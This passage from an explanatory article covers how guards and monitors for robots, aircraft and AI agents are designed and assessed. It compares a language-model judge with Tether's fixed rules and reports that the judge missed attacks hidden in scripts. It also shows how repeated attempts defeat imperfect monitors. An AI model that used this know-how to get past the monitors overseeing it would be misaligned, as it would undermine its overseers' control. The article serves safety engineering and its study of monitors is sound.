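The judge missed attacks hidden in scripts because it was given only the command that started each script. It applied the list of permitted websites inconsistently and could give different verdicts on the same run. On LinuxArena, however, the judge with Tether's rules blocked only a third as many harmless runs as Tether and missed two attacks. Many developers would probably accept a few missed attacks in return for fewer blocked harmless runs in ordinary work, though not for a database of medical records.

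Tether's perfect score comes from a comparison that its own developers ran, and that includes only runs in which Tether could follow every action. It leaves out runs that used databases or background programs, for example. Tether can block such activity altogether, but that would also stop a lot of legitimate work. Sistla and colleagues also estimate that 28.2 per cent of runs in the first benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the second can be judged only by reading their content, which no formal monitor can do. They do not report how well the judge does on those runs, where it should have its greatest advantage.

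### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

Doshi and colleagues argue that language-model judges make agents more reliable but cannot guarantee safety, because a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once. In the comparison with Tether, the default judge caught 91.6 per cent of attacks overall. At that rate, if the judge's errors are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 58 per cent chance (1 − 0.916¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

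This calculation assumes that the agent may continue after each blocked attempt. If the first blocked attempt ends the run, the attacker's chance stays at 8.4 per cent, provided nobody can start another run. This is a practical reason to record attempts, although ending runs this way would also end harmless ones after false alarms. The judge's errors may also not be independent. An attack that gets past the judge once may do so every time, while ten attempts of a kind it detects may all fail.

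A fixed rule guarantees only what somebody wrote down, but a judge can object to a harmful act that no rule mentions. For example, the privacy rule for the calendar would not stop the agent from sending Bob an insulting email or cancelling an important meeting. The ActPlane study found that 55 per cent of the developers' rules it counted concern file contents, reasoning or style. A program can check some of the rules about contents, such as a ban on a certain word, but a judge may be needed for others, which require an understanding of the text.

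A guard can combine fixed rules with a judge by blocking any call that either rejects. The judge can then add refusals but cannot lift those made by the rules, so the guarantee from the fixed rules still holds. False alarms increase, however, because the rules and the judge each add their own. Sending doubtful cases to a person reduces wrong refusals, but Doshi and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests get used to approving them. The researchers would therefore ask the user only when the decision could lead to a real loss.

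## Testing a guard and judging whether it is good enough

A guard may fail in use even if it blocked every attack in its developers' tests. It may also interrupt so much work that people switch it off, even if it misses nothing. The assessor, who decides whether others may rely on the guard, has to check for both problems. Five questions cover most of the assessment, and the table applies them to the warehouse robot's interlock, which brakes the platform if it speeds up while the arm is out.

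| Question | Test | For the interlock |
|---|---|---|
| Does the guard see what it needs? | Set up two situations that call for different decisions and compare the guard's readings | Arm folded, then arm extended with the sensor stuck at "folded" |
| Does it act in time? | Load the computer and network heavily and measure the longest delay | Braking must begin within 0.2 seconds |
| Does it fail independently? | Break each shared part in turn | Cut the power briefly while the arm is in a shelf |
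| Does the system stay useful? | Replay ordinary working days and count the interventions | Run a month of recorded shifts through the interlock |
| Does it stay valid after a change? | Repeat the other tests after every change | Heavier boxes lengthen the braking distance |

Replay means feeding recorded data to the guard and noting what it would have done. It takes little effort, and it is the best way to count false alarms because the recordings come from real work. But the robot was recorded without the guard, so it kept driving when the guard would have braked. To see what would have happened after braking, engineers need a simulator or the real machine.

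Fault injection means breaking something on purpose. Engineers can freeze a sensor, delay a message, restart a computer or make the planner issue a bad command. *Safeguarding autonomous systems*, a review of 40 papers by Müller, Jung and colleagues, includes one by Ezekiel and Lomuscio that adds faults to a model and then searches it. A value in the model may get stuck, flip or change at random, and if the rule still holds, the design tolerates that fault. The review also lists each method's assumptions, which are a good source of faults to inject. One method assumes exact knowledge of other vehicles' positions and speeds, and another assumes a simulator that never passes an unsafe policy as safe.

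Engineers can test a guard on a learned component by deliberately training the component badly. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment maker, that steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images. The team trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. Monitors based on satellite positioning, conventional image processing and motion sensors estimated how far the aircraft had strayed from the centre line, and they intervened to keep it on the runway. They could slow the aircraft as well as stop it, which gave the network time to recover and avoided some needless stops. The slides include no failure rates, and bad lighting is only one possible cause of network failure.

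Failures in real use are the best source of new tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and concluded that tests should match real use in both the mix of tasks and their length. Even a thousand ten-minute tests don't show whether a guard can stop an agent that keeps trying for two days.

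### One real alarm in a hundred

Suppose that an agent takes a million actions, ten of which are dangerous. A guard flags 99 per cent of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others (all these numbers are illustrative). It raises 9.9 real alarms on average and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If p is the share of actions that are dangerous, c the share of these that the guard catches, and f the share of harmless actions it flags, then:

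share of alarms that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Because p is so small, the result depends mostly on f:

| Guard | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Catches 99.9% instead of 99% | 10.0 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Flags 0.01% of harmless actions | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Flags 0.001% of harmless actions, but catches only 90% | 9.0 | 10 | 47% |

A benchmark with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless cases can hide this problem. With 500 of each, the same guard would raise 495 real alarms and, on average, half a false one, so nearly every alarm would be real. An assessor therefore needs both error rates separately, and an estimate of how rare danger is in actual use. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is optimistic for today's agents. Tether blocked 5 per cent of the harmless runs in one of its benchmarks, although that figure is per run, not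 per action.

Reviewing the 1,010 alarms at five minutes each would take 84 hours. A reviewer who approved every flagged action without reading it would be right 99 per cent of the time, and would get almost no feedback that anything was wrong. If weeks of false alarms lead the reviewer to approve half of the dangerous actions that the guard flags, the guard and reviewer together stop about half of all dangerous actions, even though the guard flagged nearly all of them.

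If the company lets the guard block actions without human review, and a typical task takes 100 actions, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent interrupts 9.5 per cent of harmless tasks. A slower second check on the flagged actions may work better. If it keeps 95 per cent of the real alarms and discards 99 per cent of the false ones, the reviewer receives about 19 alarms, half of them real. This assumes that the second check does not make the same mistakes as the first, which is doubtful if both are similar language models.

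A guard's quality also depends on how it handles unresolved alarms. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI halts an activity unless it can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Under such a rule, an overloaded review team causes delays instead of missed attacks. The rule takes many hours of staff time if alarms are common, since 1,010 half-hour reviews would take 505 hours.

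### How much testing can prove

Suppose that a guard fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it gets through T hours of testing without a failure is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, the testers need a run long enough that a guard with that rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of passing:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

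A claim of less than one failure in a million hours therefore needs about three million hours of operation without a failure. That is about 340 years for one robot running continuously, or three and a half years for a hundred. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. If the engineers change the guard after a failure, strictly speaking they must start counting again, because the earlier hours tested a different guard.

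Engineers learn little about the interlock from most of those hours, because it has to act only when the planner gives a bad command. If the planner gives one bad command per thousand hours, the interlock has to act about 3,000 times in three million hours. Engineers call each of these occasions a demand. With fault injection, they can produce 3,000 demands in a little over eight hours, at one every ten seconds. If the interlock passes them all, it probably fails on less than one demand in a thousand.

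In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider this kind of testing feasible down to about one failure in 10,000 demands, which takes 30,000 failure-free tests. They require that the test demands occur with the same probabilities as in real operation and that the testers can reliably tell whether each response was correct.

The first condition is hard to meet for a robot and harder for a software agent under attack. If 3,000 injected commands all arrive while the sensor is clean and the network is quiet, they provide almost no evidence about a dusty sensor on a busy network. Attackers look for an input that works and then use it repeatedly, so a failure rate measured on random inputs has little meaning against them.

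### A guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby show how to support a stronger claim than tests alone allow. Their argument began with the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many to plausibly claim it has no faults, so it was required to fail at most once in a thousand demands. The second is much simpler and does not depend on software.

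Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities understates the chance that both fail if some demands are harder than others for both. Suppose that 1 per cent of demands are hard, and that each system independently fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on no others. Each then fails on one demand in a thousand. Both fail on one in 10,000, whereas multiplying gives one in a million.

The argument avoids this by using a different probability for the simple system, the probability that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. A system with no such fault is called "perfect". Let p_A be the probability that the complex system, A, fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple system, B, is imperfect.

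1. A perfect B never fails, so the pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail, so the argument assumes the worst, that it fails whenever A does.
3. B is either perfect or not, whatever the demand. Once p_A and p_B are known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on this particular demand.

The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

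probability that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B

In practice, assessors have to estimate both numbers, and one worry can raise both estimates. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby collect such worries in a third number, C, the probability of a fault common to both systems, and assume that this fault would cause a failure on every demand. With P_A and P_B as the assessors' estimates, the result is:

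probability of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

Their example uses 0.00001 for C, 0.001 for P_A and 0.01 for P_B. The total is about 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Testing alone would require about 150,000 failure-free demands to support that figure at 95 per cent confidence. In this example, A needs only a few thousand failure-free test demands, and the analysis of B provides the rest of the support.

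Half of the total is C, the probability of a common-cause failure. If the engineers improved both P_A and P_B to 0.0001, the total would only fall by half, so C limits how low a total they can claim, however good the two systems are. Guidance for British nuclear plants recommends never claiming a probability of common-cause failure below 0.00001.

The warehouse robot needs a variant of the formula because its interlock monitors the planner continuously. If F is the rate at which the planner goes wrong, P the probability that the interlock is imperfect, and M the rate of failures from parts they share, the rate of undetected violations is at most M + F × P. With one bad command per thousand hours and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the interlock has a fault, F × P is one per million hours. But if the planner and the interlock share an arm sensor that fails once in 10,000 hours, M is a hundred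 times larger than F × P, and perfecting the interlock's program would make almost no difference.

P_B has the weakest support of the numbers. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 0.01 to 0.0001 credible for thoroughly analysed software, but they admit that nobody had experience in estimating it. A single test failure invalidates the claim, and the engineers then have to replace the whole guard. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* looks for firmer support in the operating records of earlier, similar systems. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" system, which may fail, but extremely rarely.

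A mathematical proof raises confidence that a guard is perfect but does not establish it, because the proof may rest on the wrong rule, such as a bad definition of "folded". The argument does not help with a language-model judge that has already missed attacks, because the judge's probability of imperfection is 1 and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. It could help with a small set of fixed rules, which might be perfect.

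### Guards that can cause harm

A needless stop delays the warehouse robot by only a few seconds, but other guards can cause accidents by intervening. In another example with illustrative numbers, a machine without a guard has ten accidents in a million hours. A guard would prevent 99 per cent of them, but it would also intervene needlessly once every thousand hours, and one in a hundred of those interventions would cause an equally bad accident. Over a million hours, the guard would prevent 9.9 accidents and cause ten, so the machine would be slightly safer without it.

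Littlewood and Rushby give an example from American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. The pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset and the pilots' main displays went blank for a time. The monitor had followed its rule exactly, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of a failed data connection.

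Suppressing false alarms can be just as dangerous. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit could warn of low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its warnings unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The two researchers would have preferred a monitor that checked how fuel was distributed among the tanks, since it would have reacted much earlier and seems unlikely to raise false alarms.

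### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function on the Boeing 737 MAX, acted on one faulty sensor and contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The aircraft's engines are larger than its predecessor's and mounted higher and further forward, so the control column would feel lighter than regulations allow when the nose is high relative to the airflow, for example near a stall. Boeing added MCAS to correct this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Although its purpose was to correct the handling rather than prevent a crash, MCAS worked like a guard because it compared a measurement with a threshold and then moved the controls without asking the pilots.

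The measurement was the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft has two sensors for it, but the original MCAS acted on either one alone. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right throughout the flight. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds after the pilots retracted the flaps. They countered it with switches on the control wheel, but about five seconds later it acted again. It later pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, until the pilots no longer fully countered it.

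On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew apparently cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as the emergency procedure required, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the column. The power seems to have been back on shortly before the crash, when MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that the Indonesian investigators listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the Ethiopian investigation also attributed the loss of control to a false reading from one sensor and said the crew had neither a suitable procedure nor appropriate training.

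Boeing had tested what would happen if MCAS acted by mistake. In a simulator, its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded, but they did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the false sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The test therefore left out the confusion these extra warnings caused.

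Boeing assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would recognise the problem and respond at once, so it rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The NTSB found that pilots responded differently from this assumption on all three flights, including the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when the crew eventually switched off the stabiliser's power and landed safely. It called for standard methods of checking such assumptions, and for systems that tell pilots which action matters most when several alerts come at once. A person reviewing an agent's actions would also benefit from being told which action matters most.

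FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's review of the redesign, describes changes that address each weakness:

| Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|
| Acted on one sensor | Compares both sensors and rejects the reading if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Acted again five seconds after the pilots released their switch | Acts once, and again only after the angle has returned to a low value |
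| Moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount each time, whatever its position | Stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone |

The first change would have kept MCAS from acting on the false readings in both accidents. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so MCAS has to stay off when they disagree. That is acceptable because MCAS matters only in conditions the aircraft doesn't normally enter. A guard that has to keep working after a sensor fails needs a third sensor or some other source of information.

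The last change would have helped even if nobody had anticipated the sensor fault. The original design limited each command but not their combined effect. A guard that can act repeatedly needs a limit on its total effect, and the people in charge need enough control left to overcome it. For example, a guard that is allowed to undo an agent's file changes one at a time could wipe out a day's work by undoing hundreds. Because a guard can cause harm in this way, designers should include it in the hazard analysis as a controller and list its unsafe control actions.

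The FAA had approved the original aircraft, so it was partly reviewing its own process. It brought in outside experts and other countries' regulators, and its account of the sensor fault matches those of the independent investigators.

### What standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety functions. As Müller and colleagues summarise it, safety means systematically reducing risk to a tolerable level. The 2010 edition defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range of permitted dangerous failures:

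| Level | Failures per demand, if needed at most once a year | Failures per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The robot's interlock has to act about nine times a year, so the hourly column applies. Three million hours without a failure would show only that it meets the limit for level 2, so for software the standard relies mainly on how engineers develop and check the program, with stricter methods at higher levels. The levels cover only dangerous failures, and a needless shutdown normally counts as a safe one. A high level is therefore no evidence that a guard will leave the system useful. It is also no evidence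 that the guard's interventions are harmless when it does something other than stop the system, as MCAS did.

ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise in road vehicles when every part works but a function is inadequate, such as when a camera system mistakes a white lorry for the sky. Developers have to look for situations that trigger such errors, reduce the known dangerous situations and show that unknown ones are rare enough. For a guard, this means testing the rule and the sensors in difficult conditions, as well as testing the guard with deliberately broken components.

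ASTM F3269 sets out how to build a Simplex-style guard around an aircraft function that engineers cannot fully verify. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended the practice to aircraft systems more generally. Cofer explains that such guards are attractive because aviation software rules require evidence that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else, and nobody can trace a neural network's parameters back to requirements. The hope is that a manufacturer could update a guarded network without having the aircraft certified again. Cofer says it is still an open problem whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network.

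Littlewood and Rushby report a similar trade-off in older aviation guidance, which suggests that a main system developed to level C, the third-strictest level, can meet the strictest requirements if a level A monitor watches it. Developers then have to prove more about the guard than about the main system.

IEEE 7009, published in 2024, covers fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems of all kinds. It includes procedures for measuring, testing and improving a system's ability to fail safely. Because the standard is general, designers still have to work out which fallback is safe for their machine.

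### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. It explains why the tests a system has passed are enough, which a list of those tests doesn't do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and describes the debate about applying them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, as only beginning. UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, bases its whole approach to driverless vehicles on the safety case. It lists topics the argument has to cover and requires an independent assessment, but doesn't prescribe a particular test for passing.

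For the warehouse robot, the top claim might be that the arm injures fewer than one person in five million hours. The argument would divide this into claims about the planner, the interlock and how often people are within reach, each with its own evidence. The fault tree and the event tree put the injury rate at 0.11 in a million hours, below the limit of 0.2. But the failure-mode table listed a catch that breaks once in 100,000 hours and lets the arm swing out. If somebody is within reach one time in ten, the catch alone causes one injury in a million hours, five times the limit. A reader who compared the trees with the table would reject the case, and the developers would have to fix the catch.

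That is the main benefit of writing the argument down, but it depends on having a reader who looks for flaws, because developers naturally collect evidence that supports their claim. Boeing's documented safety assessment for MCAS included its assumptions about pilots, but someone still needed to test them.

Littlewood and Rushby add that monitors should check the claims in the safety case instead of the detailed software requirements, because critical software usually meets its requirements and the serious mistakes are often in the requirements. For example, a monitor that checks whether an aircraft has enough fuel in the tanks that feed its engines can expose a fault even when every component meets its specification.

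In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment (that the model acts as its developers intend). A safety case for such a run would have to state beforehand which results would justify continuing and which would require stopping. It would also go out of date unusually fast because the run changes the model that the guard was tested on. The developers would therefore have to repeat the tests at intervals during training.
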